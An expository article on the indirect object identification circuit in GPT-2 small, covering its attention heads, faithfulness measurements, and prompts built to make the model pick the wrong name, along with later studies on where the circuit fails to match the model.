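# Adversarial prompts predicted from the indirect object identification circuit in GPT-2 small

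## The name-prediction task and the circuit found in GPT-2 small

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how trained neural networks arrive at their outputs. Researchers look for circuits, which are subsets of a model's components and connections that they propose are responsible for one behaviour. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), most of them at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, proposed a circuit that the language model GPT-2 small uses to work out which of two people in a sentence receives something. They then used their account to write ordinary-looking sentences on which they expected the model to fail. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, call this circuit the most studied in the literature on language models.

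OpenAI released GPT-2 small in 2019. It has 124 million parameters, which is tiny by present standards, and its small size is much of its appeal for this kind of work. The model reads text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words). At each position, it computes a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary as a candidate for the next one. A fixed formula turns the logits into probabilities.

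GPT-2 small has 12 layers, each with 12 attention heads (144 in all) and a block of ordinary neurons called an MLP. Every position in the text has its own running vector, the residual stream, and each component reads its input from that vector and adds its output back in. Only attention heads move information between positions. At each position, a head computes a query and compares it with the keys at that position and all earlier ones. The better the query matches a position's key, the more the head attends to that position and the more of its value it copies. A head's label gives its layer and its number within the layer, both counted from zero, so 8.6 is head 6 of layer 8.

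### The task and how to score it

Indirect object identification (IOI) is the task of continuing a sentence like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The right answer is Mary, the indirect object (IO), and the wrong one is John, the subject (S). John occurs twice, at positions S1 and S2, and Mary once, at IO1. The model makes its prediction at the last position of the prompt, called END, which here is the word "to".

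Wang and colleagues generated their prompts from 15 templates, such as "While [B] and [A] were commuting to the [PLACE], [B] gave a [OBJECT] to". They drew the names from a list of 100 English first names and the places and objects from a hand-made list of 20 common words. Each name, place and object is a single token, so that positions line up across prompts. Each template also has a second version with the first two names swapped, because otherwise a model could solve the task by always picking the second name.

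Their main measure is the logit difference, the model's score for IO minus its score for S. It averaged 3.56 over 100,000 prompts. A difference of that size on a single prompt makes Mary about 35 times as probable as John. The model scored IO above S on 99.3% of the prompts. He, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Same behavior, different mechanism*, repeated the measurement with 12 templates and 149 names and got 99.6% on 4,096 prompts, so the near-perfect baseline does not depend on one set of sentences.

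GPT-2 small's success rate depends on how success is defined. The error rate used by Wang and colleagues compares only the two names, so a prompt counts as a success if Mary outscores John, even when some other word outscores both. The average probability of the IO name was only 49%, so about half the probability went to John and to everything else that might follow "gave a drink to". Moghadasi and Ghaderi (2026), in *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations*, applied a stricter test. They let GPT-2 small continue 300 prompts and counted a success only if the first word it produced was the IO name. By that standard, it succeeded on 79.7% of the prompts. Of the 61 failures, 42 came from the 45 prompts in which the object changing hands was "the keys". On prompts with the other seven objects, the model failed 7.5% of the time. Their prompts differ from those Wang and colleagues used, so the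 two studies' percentages are not strictly comparable.

### Three steps, and the heads that carry them out

Wang and colleagues sum up the circuit as a three-step algorithm:

1. Find the names in the sentence (Mary, John, John).
2. Remove those that are repeated (John).
3. Output the one left (Mary).

The second step gives an answer only if exactly one name is not repeated, and the adversarial prompts exploit this dependence.

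In the model, the steps correspond to groups of heads working at different positions and in successive layers. The process starts at S2, the second "John", where Duplicate Token Heads attend back to S1, the first "John", and write information about its position. Induction Heads produce much the same result less directly. First, Previous Token Heads copy information about "John" from S1 to the next word, "went". At S2, the Induction Heads then match the new "John" against that copy and attend to "went". Earlier research had already described induction heads as continuing repeated sequences. If A B has occurred and A comes up again, they raise the score of B. In this circuit, their output instead acts as a pointer to S1 and signals that the name is a repeat. Wang and colleagues did not establish how the heads produce that pointer.

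All of this information is at S2, but the model makes its prediction at END. The S-Inhibition Heads at END put about half their attention (0.51 on average) on S2 and copy the information about the repeated name to END. It enters the queries of the next group, the Name Mover Heads, which attend from END to the names in the sentence and copy whichever name they attend to. The altered queries shift attention away from the two occurrences of "John" and toward "Mary", which receives 0.59 of it on average. The Name Mover Heads then copy "Mary", which raises its logit.

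There is fairly direct evidence that Name Movers copy names. The more attention one of them gives to a name, the more its output raises that name's logit, with a correlation above 0.81. Wang and colleagues also simulated what each head would write if it attended only to a given name. That name was among the top five outputs more than 95% of the time for the three Name Movers, compared with less than 20% for an average head.

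The circuit has two further classes of heads. When Wang and colleagues knocked out all three Name Movers, the logit difference fell by only 5%, because other heads, eight of which they named Backup Name Mover Heads, made up most of the loss. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, dispute that such heads switch on after the knockout. They argue that the heads were already counteracting the Name Movers' signal before it was removed, and report that seven of the ten heads they could test in this circuit fit that pattern. Negative Name Mover Heads lower the score of the name they attend to, the reverse of copying. *Copy Suppression* (2023) explains this as a general mechanism for lowering the scores of tokens that the model already predicts.

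| Class | Heads | Active at | Role |
|---|---|---|---|
| Previous Token | 2.2, 4.11 | the word after S1 | copy information about S one position on |
| Duplicate Token | 0.1, 3.0, 0.10 | S2 | point to the earlier occurrence, S1 |
| Induction | 5.5, 6.9, 5.8, 5.9 | S2 | point to S1 by way of the word after it |
| S-Inhibition | 7.3, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10 | END | turn the Name Movers' attention away from S |
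| Name Mover | 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 | END | copy the name they attend to |
| Negative Name Mover | 10.7, 11.10 | END | lower the name they attend to |
| Backup Name Mover | 9.0, 9.7, 10.1, 10.2, 10.6, 10.10, 11.2, 11.9 | END | mostly copy names once the Name Movers are out |

Heads 0.10, 5.8 and 5.9 are weaker members of their classes, with more diffuse attention. The table covers the 26 heads in the 2022 preprint. Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2023) give the total as 28, still in seven classes, in the abstract of the version they presented at ICLR, a machine learning conference.

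The S-Inhibition Heads are the bottleneck in this chain, and He and colleagues have since tested them independently. They paired each prompt with a donor prompt that differed only in the repeated name. For example, "John gave a drink to" became "Mary gave a drink to", which changed the right answer to John. They then ran the original prompt with the output of a few heads at END replaced by their output from the donor run. Replacing three heads, 7.9, 8.6 and 8.10, switched the model to the donor's answer on 90.5% of 2,048 pairs. Replacing the best two heads switched it on 46.6%, and replacing the best single head on 7.2%. These head numbers are specific to the weights that OpenAI released. In five models of the same design, trained from different random starting points, replacing two heads was enough to switch the answer, but the pair was different in each model.

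### The position signal and the token signal

The output of the S-Inhibition Heads at END has two parts. The token signal carries the identity of the repeated name, John, and steers the model away from that name wherever it appears. The position signal carries the position of S1 and steers the model away from whichever name is there. The two signals always agree in an ordinary IOI prompt, so Wang and colleagues had to construct cases in which they differ. They ran the model on altered prompts, recorded the output of the S-Inhibition Heads, and inserted it into the run on the original prompt.

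Let S_pos be 1 if the inserted position signal matches the original prompt and −1 if it points to the other name's slot. Let S_tok be 1 if the inserted token signal carries the original S name, 0 if it carries an unrelated name and −1 if it carries the IO name. Across the six combinations, a simple sum came close to the measured results:

logit difference ≈ 2.31 S_pos + 0.99 S_tok

The mean error was 7% of the normal logit difference. Position counts for more than twice as much as identity.

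One such swap runs the model on the usual sentence, "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", but inserts the S-Inhibition output from "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to". John is the repeated name in both, so S_tok is 1. But the first John in the altered sentence is where Mary is in the original, so S_pos is −1. The formula gives −2.31 + 0.99 = −1.32, and the measured average for this kind of swap was −0.99. Both values have the opposite sign from normal, meaning the model scores John above Mary. This happens because the position signal steers the Name Movers away from Mary's position, and the correct token signal is too weak to compensate. With both signals inverted, the measured value was −3.16, close to the normal value with its sign reversed.

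The position signal comes from the Duplicate Token and Induction Heads at S2. When Wang and colleagues altered only the position information in these heads' output, the logit difference fell at least 88% as much as when they altered the S-Inhibition Heads directly. Changing which name was repeated, without moving it, had less than 8% of that effect.

The meaning of "position" here is less settled. Lengthening the start of the sentence barely changed the logit difference (3.57 against 3.56), so the signal cannot be a plain count from the beginning of the text. Wang and colleagues guessed that it mostly encodes the distance between S1 and S2, but admitted that their evidence was incomplete. *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) uses a method that breaks a layer's output into simpler features, and concludes instead that the signal records whether the repeated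 name came before or after the "and" in "Mary and John". Both readings fit the worked case above, because swapping the first two names changes both the distance and the side of the "and" on which the repeated name appears.

### Tracing the circuit and measuring its share

Wang and colleagues found the heads by working backwards from the output with a technique they named path patching. They ran the model on an IOI prompt but replaced one head's contribution to one chosen destination with its contribution from a run on a prompt with three unrelated names. If the logit difference dropped, the route from that head to that destination carried information the task depends on. They found the Name Movers by testing routes to the logits, then the S-Inhibition Heads by testing routes to the Name Movers' queries, and continued in this way back to the early layers.

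To test the circuit as a whole, they had to disable every head outside it. They used mean ablation because the more obvious method, setting a head's output to zero, gave noisy results, perhaps because later components rely on the head's average output as a constant. Mean ablation replaces the output with its average over a set of reference prompts built on the same template. These prompts contain three different names, as in "When Anna and Tom went to the store, Paul gave a drink to". Averaging over them preserves the grammar and the fact that a name comes next, but removes the information that a name was repeated. An average over ordinary IOI prompts would have kept that information, because they all repeat a name.

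With everything else ablated in this way, the circuit's average logit difference came within 0.46 of the full model's 3.56, a recovery of 87%. This faithfulness is high for a circuit that contains 1.1% of all the pairings of a head with a token position. However, the MLPs were running normally throughout, and knocking out all of them except the first lowers the logit difference to −1.1. A high faithfulness score also does not show that a circuit is complete. A cut-down version without the Backup and Negative Name Movers came within 0.1 of the full model, though it leaves out heads that plainly affect the output. Harder tests exposed gaps in the larger circuit too.

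The 87% figure also depends on the ablation method, as Miller and colleagues found when they re-ran the test with small changes. Wang and colleagues had defined their circuit as a set of connections between heads but tested it by ablating whole heads. When Miller and colleagues ablated the connections instead, the median score rose well above 100%, meaning that the isolated circuit favoured the right name more strongly than the full model does. Scores fell when they ablated heads at every token position, and also when they used activations from a single three-name prompt in place of an average.

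Even with the method held fixed, the result varied widely from prompt to prompt. The middle half of the prompts covered a range of up to 50 percentage points, and some outliers reached tens of thousands of percent, presumably because the full model's logit difference was close to zero on those prompts, which makes the ratio very large. Miller and colleagues conclude that the circuit matches the model on average but not on many individual prompts.

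## Designing the adversarial prompts and measuring their effect

Wang and colleagues reasoned that if GPT-2 small distinguishes Mary from John by detecting which name is repeated, it should have no basis for choosing between them when a sentence repeats both. They built such sentences by adding one more mention of the indirect object to ordinary prompts.

### From the algorithm to a prompt

The example prompt is "John and Mary went to the store. Mary had a good day ...". The filler sentence in the middle doesn't change the right answer, which is still Mary because John is the one giving. A human reader would hardly notice the filler.

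The three-step algorithm fails on this prompt. Step one collects the names John, Mary, Mary and John. Step two removes both names because each is repeated, so step three has no name to output.

The prediction is less clear-cut at the level of heads, because the circuit never removes a name outright. The Duplicate Token and Induction Heads should detect the repeated "Mary" as they do the repeated "John". If the S-Inhibition Heads at END pick up both signals, they will steer the Name Movers away from Mary as well as from John. Two signals of equal strength would cancel and leave a logit difference near zero. This derivation assumes that the S-Inhibition Heads attend to the second "Mary", which the original analysis of the circuit could not check because ordinary prompts have no second "Mary". On the new prompts, Wang and colleagues did see these heads attend to the extra mention as well as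 to S2.

They wrote five filler sentences, meant to be independent of the context. With Mary as the indirect object, they read:

- Mary had a good day.
- Mary was enjoying the situation.
- Mary was tired.
- Mary enjoyed being with a friend.
- Mary was an enthusiast person.

All five fillers begin with Mary's name and make her the grammatical subject, which makes the results harder to interpret. Nine of the 15 ordinary templates have two sentences, so a filler fits between them. The other six have only one and would need rewording to fit a filler. Wang and colleagues list the fillers but not the reworked templates, so the ordinary and adversarial prompts may differ in slightly more than the added sentence.

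### The control and the results

An extra sentence might confuse a small model whatever its content. To test this, Wang and colleagues made a control set from the same modified templates, but used the subject's name in the extra sentence, as in "John had a good day." John then appears three times and Mary once, so the algorithm still gives Mary.

| Prompts | Mean logit difference | Mean probability of IO | Error rate |
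|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 3.55 | 0.49 | 0.7% |
| Filler repeats S | 3.64 | 0.59 | 0.4% |
| Filler repeats IO | 1.23 | 0.36 | 23.4% |

The control prompts were slightly easier for GPT-2 small than the ordinary ones, so the extra sentence, the greater length and the fourth mention of a name did not cause the errors. The errors depend on which of the two names the filler contains.

Read literally, the algorithm implies no preference between the names once both occur twice, so the logit difference should be zero and the error rate 50%. The measured logit difference fell by only about two-thirds, and the model still scored Mary above John on 76.6% of the prompts. Wang and colleagues were right about the direction of the effect but published no prediction of its size, and the size that follows most naturally from their algorithm is far too large.

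The error rate rose 33-fold while the mean logit difference fell by two-thirds, because the error rate counts only prompts whose logit difference is below zero. If the logit differences roughly follow a bell curve, an error rate of 0.7% around a mean of 3.55 implies a standard deviation of about 1.4. Lowering the mean to 1.23 without changing the spread would put about 20% of prompts below zero, close to the measured 23.4%. A general weakening across all prompts could therefore produce most of the errors, even if there is no particular group of sentences on which the model fails. Wang and colleagues do not split the results by filler, template or name order, so their averages cannot rule out such a group.

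Most of the probability lost by "Mary" seems to have gone to "John". A logit difference of 1.23 makes John about 0.29 times as probable as Mary, compared with 0.03 on ordinary prompts. Multiplying these ratios by Mary's average probability puts John at roughly 10%, up from between 1% and 2%. The estimate is rough because averages do not combine exactly this way, but the increase accounts for most of the 13 percentage points that Mary lost. Other continuations, such as "her", apparently gained much less.

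### Rival explanations and missing controls

The direction of the effect was not obvious in advance. Language models tend to copy words that have already appeared, so a second "Mary" might have been expected to make Mary more likely. Dahiya and Blondin (2026), in *Copying Before Suppression*, show that this tendency can dominate in a partly trained model. They studied Pythia, a family of language models with public checkpoints from throughout training. After 2,000 of 143,000 training steps, the 160-million-parameter version chose the right name on only 31.7% of ordinary IOI prompts. Its mean logit difference was −0.753, so on average it preferred the name that occurs twice. By the end of training, the mean was +3.790.

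Dahiya and Blondin traced part of the early error to a set of attention heads that write the repeated name. When they replaced these heads' output at END with an average over prompts without a repeat, the logit difference rose by 0.804. When they changed the name that the heads read at S1, the heads began to support the substituted name, which is good evidence that they copy the name they read. A head that lowers the repeated name's score became effective only later in training. Dahiya and Blondin used ordinary prompts and a different model, though two GPT-2 training runs showed a related reversal. Repetition can evidently raise or lower a name's score, depending on which mechanism is stronger, and Wang and colleagues predicted the right direction for GPT-2 small.

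The results count against recency as an explanation for the same reason. If the model simply favoured the most recent name outside the giving clause, the Mary filler would have improved its performance.

A rival explanation based on grammatical roles fits the results better. In the adversarial prompts, Mary has just been the subject of a sentence. If the model has learned that a person who has just been the subject is less likely to be the recipient, a Mary filler would lower Mary's score and a John filler would lower John's, which is the pattern in the table. The control cannot separate this explanation from duplicate detection, because each filler both repeats a name and makes that person the subject.

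The control also does not test the effect of the distance between the two Johns. The Mary filler moves S2 further from S1, which might weaken the position signal if it encodes that distance, as Wang and colleagues guessed. The John filler lengthens the gap too, but it also adds another "John" a few words before S2, so the nearest earlier mention is closer than before. Its good score therefore does not show that a longer gap is harmless.

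A few further fillers would separate these possibilities, and Wang and colleagues report none of them:

- A sentence about nobody, such as "The weather was fine", would lengthen the gap without repeating a name or introducing a new subject.
- A sentence about a third person, such as "Anna had a good day", would add a recent subject but leave Mary unrepeated.
- "She had a good day" would make Mary the subject without repeating the word "Mary", at least when the two names suggest different genders.

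If the last of these caused as many errors as "Mary had a good day", duplicate detection would be a poor explanation. Someone has since run the reverse test, which repeats the word but not the person.

### Other ways of repeating the name

Nainani and colleagues (2024) tested GPT-2 small on two new sets of prompts, DoubleIO and TripleIO, in which the IO name appears two and three times respectively. A DoubleIO prompt might read "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary was happy ...", where Mary is the IO. On average, the model still preferred the IO name in both sets, but less strongly with each extra mention. The mean logit difference was 3.484 on their ordinary prompts, 2.118 on DoubleIO and 1.227 on TripleIO.

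They also found that the model did better when the IO name came first. The same effect may appear in ordinary prompts. *GPT-2 Sometimes Fails at IOI* reports an error rate of 1.348% over roughly nine million prompts, covering every combination of the original names, places and objects in the templates that put S first. That is about twice the 0.7% that Wang and colleagues measured on a mix of both orders.

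Nainani and colleagues describe the model as right about 89% of the time on DoubleIO prompts, but they probably calculated this figure from the average logit difference, 2.118, rather than by counting correct answers. The logistic function, 1/(1 + e^−x), converts a logit difference x into the probability of the right name when only the two names are considered, and it gives 89% for x = 2.118. When x is an average, the result can differ from the share of prompts on which the right name has the higher logit. For the ordinary prompts of Wang and colleagues, the function gives 97.2%, while the counted share was 99.3%. With a spread like the one estimated above, a count on DoubleIO would probably also give around 90%, but the published figure should not be compared with the 23.4% as if both were measured error rates.

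An August 2026 post on the forum LessWrong describes a test that repeats the name without referring to the person again. The second "Mary" is part of a place name: "Later, John and Mary went to Mary Park. John gave a drink to". The comparison prompt replaces that "Mary" with a neutral word, such as "Cedar". Eight templates and 16 pairs of names gave 128 matched pairs of prompts. The prompts in each pair differ only in that word, so the comparison is better controlled than in the original experiment.

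The effect was small. The logit difference fell by 0.23 on average, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.08 to 0.38. The share of prompts on which Mary outscored John fell from 95.4% to 94.5%, a change of about one prompt in the whole set.

| How the prompt repeats the IO name | Mentions of IO | Fall in mean logit difference |
|---|---|---|
| Filler sentence (Wang and colleagues) | 2 | 2.32 |
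| DoubleIO (Nainani and colleagues) | 2 | 1.37 |
| TripleIO (Nainani and colleagues) | 3 | 2.26 |
| "Mary Park", against a neutral word | 2 | 0.23 |

Three of these rows have the same number of mentions, but the largest fall among them is ten times the smallest, so the size of the fall cannot depend only on the number of mentions.

The post's attention measurements suggest where the difference arises. From the "Mary" in "Mary Park", the Duplicate Token Heads put an average of 0.53 to 0.57 of their attention on the first "Mary", about the same as for a real repeat of the subject. The early part of the circuit therefore seems to detect the repetition. But the S-Inhibition Heads mostly kept attending to S2. One of them did not change, and two others shifted noticeably toward the extra "Mary" while still favouring S2 on average. The Name Movers still attended mainly to the indirect object. The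 Negative Name Movers shifted toward the extra mention much more than the Name Movers did, and the post leaves the reason open. Because these measurements involved no intervention, they do not establish what caused the small drop.

These results fit the weak point in the derivation. A repeated name should do serious damage only if the S-Inhibition Heads carry information about the repetition to END, and in "Mary Park" they mostly do not. A plausible reason is that Mary opens a clause as its subject in the filler sentences, just as John does at S2, but follows "went to" in the place name. GPT-2 small reads from left to right, so the later word "Park" cannot have marked "Mary" as part of a place name at the position of "Mary" itself. The heads must be responding to the words before the name, or to something that later positions contribute to the query at END.

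Distance could also matter. The extra "Mary" in the place name comes three words after the first "Mary", compared with five in the original example, so the pointer back to the first may differ. The choice of baseline probably adds to the contrast too. The fall of 2.32 is measured against prompts with no filler, so it includes any drop caused by moving S2 away from S1, whereas the "Mary Park" comparison holds that distance fixed. None of this explains why DoubleIO prompts, which also make Mary the subject of a clause, lowered the logit difference by only 1.37. The two experiments used different fillers and different ordinary prompts, so explaining the smaller drop would require varying these one at a time.

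Two further results also suggest that wording matters. Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Circuits*, tested GPT-2 small on two sets of 100 IOI prompts with distracting material before the final name. The sample prompt for each set mentions the IO name twice and the S name three times. In the first sample, both people act in the middle clause. Nicholas looks around the school while Jennifer talks about a snack, and Nicholas then gives the snack to Jennifer. In the sample from the second set, called IOI-Hard, only the future recipient acts in the middle clause. Elizabeth repeatedly asks Allison about a necklace before Allison gives her one. The model got 98% of the first set right and 79% of IOI-Hard.

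The lower score fits the idea that a repeat does more harm when it makes the recipient the only recent subject. This support is weak because the sets differ in other ways and one sample may not represent a hundred prompts. Anani and colleagues also required the right name to be the model's top prediction among all words, so the 21% of prompts they counted as failures may include some on which the right name still outscored the wrong one.

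### Larger models

No one seems to have published the same measurement for a model larger than GPT-2 small. The closest studies use ordinary prompts. In *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models*, Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2023) found that GPT-2 Medium, which has about three times as many parameters, preferred the right name on all 1,000 of their examples. In *Transformers Converge to Invariant Algorithmic Cores*, Schiffman (2026) tested six models, from GPT-2 small up to the 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5, on pairs of prompts that differ only in which name occurs twice. In all six, reversing a small part of the model's internal state at either S2 or END was enough to make it prefer the wrong name.

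Larger models thus also rely on information that arises at the second mention of the subject, so a repeated IO name would plausibly affect them too. The effect may be smaller in GPT-2 Medium. Merullo and colleagues found the same classes of heads there, but the most important head for the logit difference was a negative one that attends only to S2 and directly lowers John's score. If it still did so after Mary was repeated, it would help the model answer correctly even though Mary was no longer the only unrepeated name. If it also attended to the second "Mary", that advantage would shrink or disappear. Ordinary prompts cannot show which would happen.

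## Checking whether the circuit explains the failures

Wang and colleagues correctly predicted that a second "Mary" would worsen GPT-2 small's performance, but they admit they do not fully understand how. They saw the S-Inhibition Heads attend to the extra mention (position IO2), but they did not analyse what the heads read there.

The failure might also have come from outside the circuit, because Wang and colleagues ran these prompts only on the full model, where the MLPs and all the other heads were also active. Running the circuit alone would test more directly whether it fails in the same way. They left that to later work.

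### The circuit alone does better than the model

Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues (2024) ran this check on their DoubleIO and TripleIO prompts in *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability*. If the published circuit produces the failure, its preference for the right name should weaken along with the model's, but the circuit's preference hardly weakened.

| Mean logit difference | DoubleIO | TripleIO |
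|---|---|---|
| Full model | 2.118 | 1.227 |
| Published circuit alone | 2.722 (129% of the model) | 3.174 (259%) |
| Circuit with connections from the extra mentions restored | 1.621 (77%) | 0.974 (79%) |

The third "Mary" lowered the full model's score, but the circuit scored higher on TripleIO than on DoubleIO. Its TripleIO score of 3.174 is close to the 3.10 that Wang and colleagues measured for their circuit on ordinary prompts. When the rest of the model was ablated, the extra mentions of "Mary" apparently lowered the score very little.

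Nainani and colleagues call the reason S2 Hacking. It follows from the way the published circuit ties each head to a position. In "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary was happy ...", it works like this:

1. In the full model, the duplicate-detecting heads (3.0, 5.5, 5.9 and the others in their two classes) run at every position. They can therefore register the repeat of "Mary" at IO2 as well as the repeat of "John" at S2.
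2. The published circuit keeps these heads only at S2. At IO2, mean ablation removes their signal.
3. The S-Inhibition Heads at END can still attend to IO2, but they no longer find the duplicate heads' signal there. The only such signal left comes from S2 and concerns John.
4. The Name Movers turn away from John alone and copy "Mary".

To keep the heads at S2 and disable them at IO2, an experimenter has to know which of the two repeated names is the subject. The model is supposed to work that out, so the ablation does part of the circuit's task. This problem doesn't arise on ordinary prompts, because only one name occurs twice.

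Nainani and colleagues then restored 10 connections that carry information from IO2. This lowered the circuit's score on DoubleIO from 2.722 to 1.621 and needed no heads from outside the circuit. On TripleIO, restoring 20 connections lowered the score from 3.174 to 0.974. The paper's text gives this as 0.79 of the model's score, but a table gives 0.778. The text is probably right, because 0.974 divided by the model's score of 1.227 is 0.79.

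This is good evidence that the circuit's heads can produce the failure once they receive the missing input. The repaired circuit recovers somewhat less of the model's score than the original circuit did on ordinary prompts (87%), but its score now moves in the right direction. The repaired circuit could still roughly match the model's average while failing on different sentences.

### Why the failure is only partial

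Nainani and colleagues found that S-Inhibition Head 8.6 divides its attention between the second "John" (S2) and the second "Mary" (IO2), while heads 7.3 and 7.9 still attend mainly to S2. This may explain why the three-step algorithm overestimates how much the second "Mary" hurts performance. The signals suppressing "John" and "Mary" would cancel only if the S-Inhibition Heads gave both repeats equal weight. Because two of the four heads still favor S2, the circuit should suppress "John" more than "Mary", which would leave the logit difference smaller but usually positive.

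The swapping experiment by He and colleagues fits this explanation, because changing a single S-Inhibition Head rarely switched the model's answer. The "Mary Park" prompts fit too, since these heads mostly kept attending to S2 and the damage was small. But attention only shows where a head reads from, so the explanation still needs a causal test. One test would be to block head 8.6 from attending to IO2 and measure how much of the lost logit difference returns.

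The order of the names also matters. Nainani and colleagues observed that it affects head 2.2, one of the two Previous Token Heads, which copy a name's information to the next word. In "Mary and John went", the word after "Mary" is "and" and the word after "John" is "went", so swapping the names changes which word receives each name's information. This may be part of the reason the model did better when the IO name came first, but this is a guess.

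More recent work supports a general effect of name order. Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026), in *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, trace a separate circuit for each prompt. They take a head that attends from one position to another, split its input into the contributions of earlier components, and remove the most influential contributions until the attention drops below a threshold. They then repeat this for the components they found, working back to the start of the model.

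In GPT-2 small, the resulting circuits fall into clusters that depend strongly on which name comes first. Heads in different clusters receive different signals, which Franco and colleagues interpret as distinct mechanisms for finding the IO name. In Pythia-160M, the circuits depend more on small changes in wording. A single circuit averaged over both name orders may therefore combine mechanisms that respond differently to a repeated IO name. Nobody seems to have traced the adversarial prompts in this way.

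### The verbal account and the ablated circuit

"The circuit" can mean two things here, and they lead to different predictions for the adversarial prompts. It can mean the verbal account of what the heads do, which Wang and colleagues used to derive their prompts. It can also mean a list of heads at particular positions and a rule for disabling everything else. Someone who used this ablated circuit to simulate the full model would have predicted little or no damage from a second "Mary".

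Wang and colleagues define a circuit's output as what the model computes when everything outside the circuit is knocked out. This definition supports the formal version, and under it the published circuit fails to reproduce the effect they predicted from it.

One can defend the circuit on the grounds that its position labels were written for prompts with no IO2, so they don't specify what should happen there. Disabling the duplicate-detecting heads at that position is only one way to extend the circuit. Keeping them active at every repeated name would be closer to the verbal account, and the repair by Nainani and colleagues moves toward this. On this view, the heads do what Wang and colleagues described, but the formal circuit was too narrow.

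Under this defence, the 87% faithfulness score belongs to the narrow circuit, on prompts where the repeat is always at S2. The score supports the verbal account only for those prompts, because the test never required the heads to handle a repeat anywhere else. Miller and colleagues argue more generally that the choice of ablation partly determines the task a circuit has to perform. Here, the ablation left the circuit with a much easier task than the model's.

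### Errors on ordinary prompts

GPT-2 small also makes occasional mistakes on ordinary prompts, where neither S2 Hacking nor a repeated IO name can be involved. These mistakes are a separate test of whether the circuit explains the model's failures.

*Adversarial Circuit Evaluation* (uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) compared the circuit with the model on individual prompts to find the worst cases. The study paired 1,000 IOI prompts with 1,000 three-name prompts and used resample ablation, which replaces an output with its value from one other prompt instead of an average. It measured the gap between the circuit's predictions and the model's with the KL divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical. When both prompts in a pair had the same place and object, the divergence averaged 0.59, but one pair in a thousand exceeded 3.85.

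In all ten of the worst-matched cases that uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso list, the model gave the right name and the circuit gave the subject's name. Eight cases involved a kiss, a necklace or a ring, and the researchers suggested that some components outside the circuit become active only when the object is romantic. But the other two cases involved basketballs, and the study did not identify the components. There is firmer evidence that the object affects how well the circuit matches the model, even though the three-step algorithm does not use the object.

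In these cases, the circuit fails where the model succeeds. Zhang, Geng and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation*, tested whether the circuit also reproduces the model's errors. They generated 100,000 ordinary prompts, and GPT-2 small preferred the wrong name on 884 of them. They then ran the 26-head circuit on those 884 prompts and on a sample of 10,000 that the model had answered correctly, and counted how often the circuit chose the same name as the model.

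| Replacement for outputs outside the circuit | Agreement when the model is right | Agreement when the model is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Average over three-name prompts | 99.5% | 15.2% |
| Value from one three-name prompt | 91.2% | 40.6% |

Under mean ablation, the circuit matched 15.2% of the model's errors and gave the right name on nearly all the other prompts the model got wrong. Picking one of the two names at random would match half of the errors. As on DoubleIO, the circuit did the task better than the model whose behaviour it is meant to explain.

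The circuit's overall error rate doesn't show how rarely it fails on the same prompts as the model. Scaled to the full 100,000 prompts, the mean-ablation figures imply that the circuit makes about 630 errors, not far from the model's 884, but only about 134 are on prompts the model also gets wrong. Resampling reproduces more of the model's errors, but it also makes the circuit wrong on roughly 9,000 prompts, most of which the model gets right.

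Errors tend to occur when the two names have similar scores, so a small disturbance could easily change the answer. To check whether this explained the circuit's mismatch with the model's errors, Zhang and colleagues paired each error with a correct answer that had an equally narrow margin. Under mean ablation, the circuit still matched 94.9% of the correct answers but only 14.8% of the errors, so it gave the right name in most close cases, whichever name the model had given. Under resampling, the gap shrank to 31 percentage points, so narrow margins explain more of the difference there.

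Circuits found by automated methods have the same problem as the one assembled by hand. Zhang and colleagues tested three such methods, which select connections to match the model's full output, including its mistakes. Under mean ablation, the resulting circuits reproduced between 11.4% and 41.7% of the errors. Giving errors half the total weight during one method's search raised the share of errors reproduced from 9.3% to 37.0%, but lowered agreement on correct answers from 98.7% to 91.0%.

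### What the circuit leaves out

To find the missing causes, Zhang and colleagues searched for parts of the model that would restore the errors. They considered adding 3,574 nodes to the circuit, each one head at one position, and selected 63. The original circuit has 26 nodes, so the extension more than triples its size. They then tested the extended circuit on 26,000 new prompts, 225 of which the model got wrong.

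The extended circuit reproduced 75.1% of the model's errors, up from 14.2%, while agreement on correct answers fell from 99.34% to 98.93%. It reproduced 137 more errors and matched 106 fewer correct answers. These counts are close despite the small percentage drop because correct answers are much more common than errors.

Two controls help show that the choice of nodes mattered. Random extensions with a matching structure reproduced between 17% and 41% of the errors, with a median of 29%. Some of the improvement therefore comes from restoring more of the model, whichever parts are restored, but the selected nodes did far better. Adding a constant bias toward the subject's name reproduced 20.4% of the errors, with the same loss of correct answers. Under resampling, the extension also raised agreement on errors from 40.9% to 60.9% and on correct answers from 91.4% to 97.7%.

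Zhang and colleagues identified two mechanisms behind the 137 recovered errors. In the more common one, restored heads bring in information about the object, which changes how the S-Inhibition Heads process the repeated name at S2. The altered signal then shifts the Name Movers' attention toward the subject. In one example, the right answer is Sara, but the extended circuit, like the model, answers Courtney.

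When Zhang and colleagues inserted only this altered signal into the original circuit, the circuit gave the model's wrong answer on 120 of the 137 prompts. They also replaced the object information with what the same heads would have read from the word "snack", which restored the right answer on 107 prompts. When they repeated the replacement but held the S-Inhibition Heads' output fixed, 68 of those corrections disappeared. Most, but not all, of the object's influence therefore passes through the S-Inhibition Heads.

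These interventions do not identify which property of the object matters, which is hard to establish. For example, Moghadasi and Ghaderi found an internal feature that closely tracked failures on "the keys", but removing it did not restore accuracy.

In the other mechanism, five heads in the first layer (0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.6 and 0.10) change how the model represents the IO name at its own position. As a result, the Name Movers attend to it less and the Negative Name Movers attend to it more, both of which favour the subject. Inserting the altered keys at that position reproduced 35 of the 137 errors, while inserting them at the other positions reproduced none. Two of the five heads, 0.1 and 0.10, are already in the published circuit, but only at S2.

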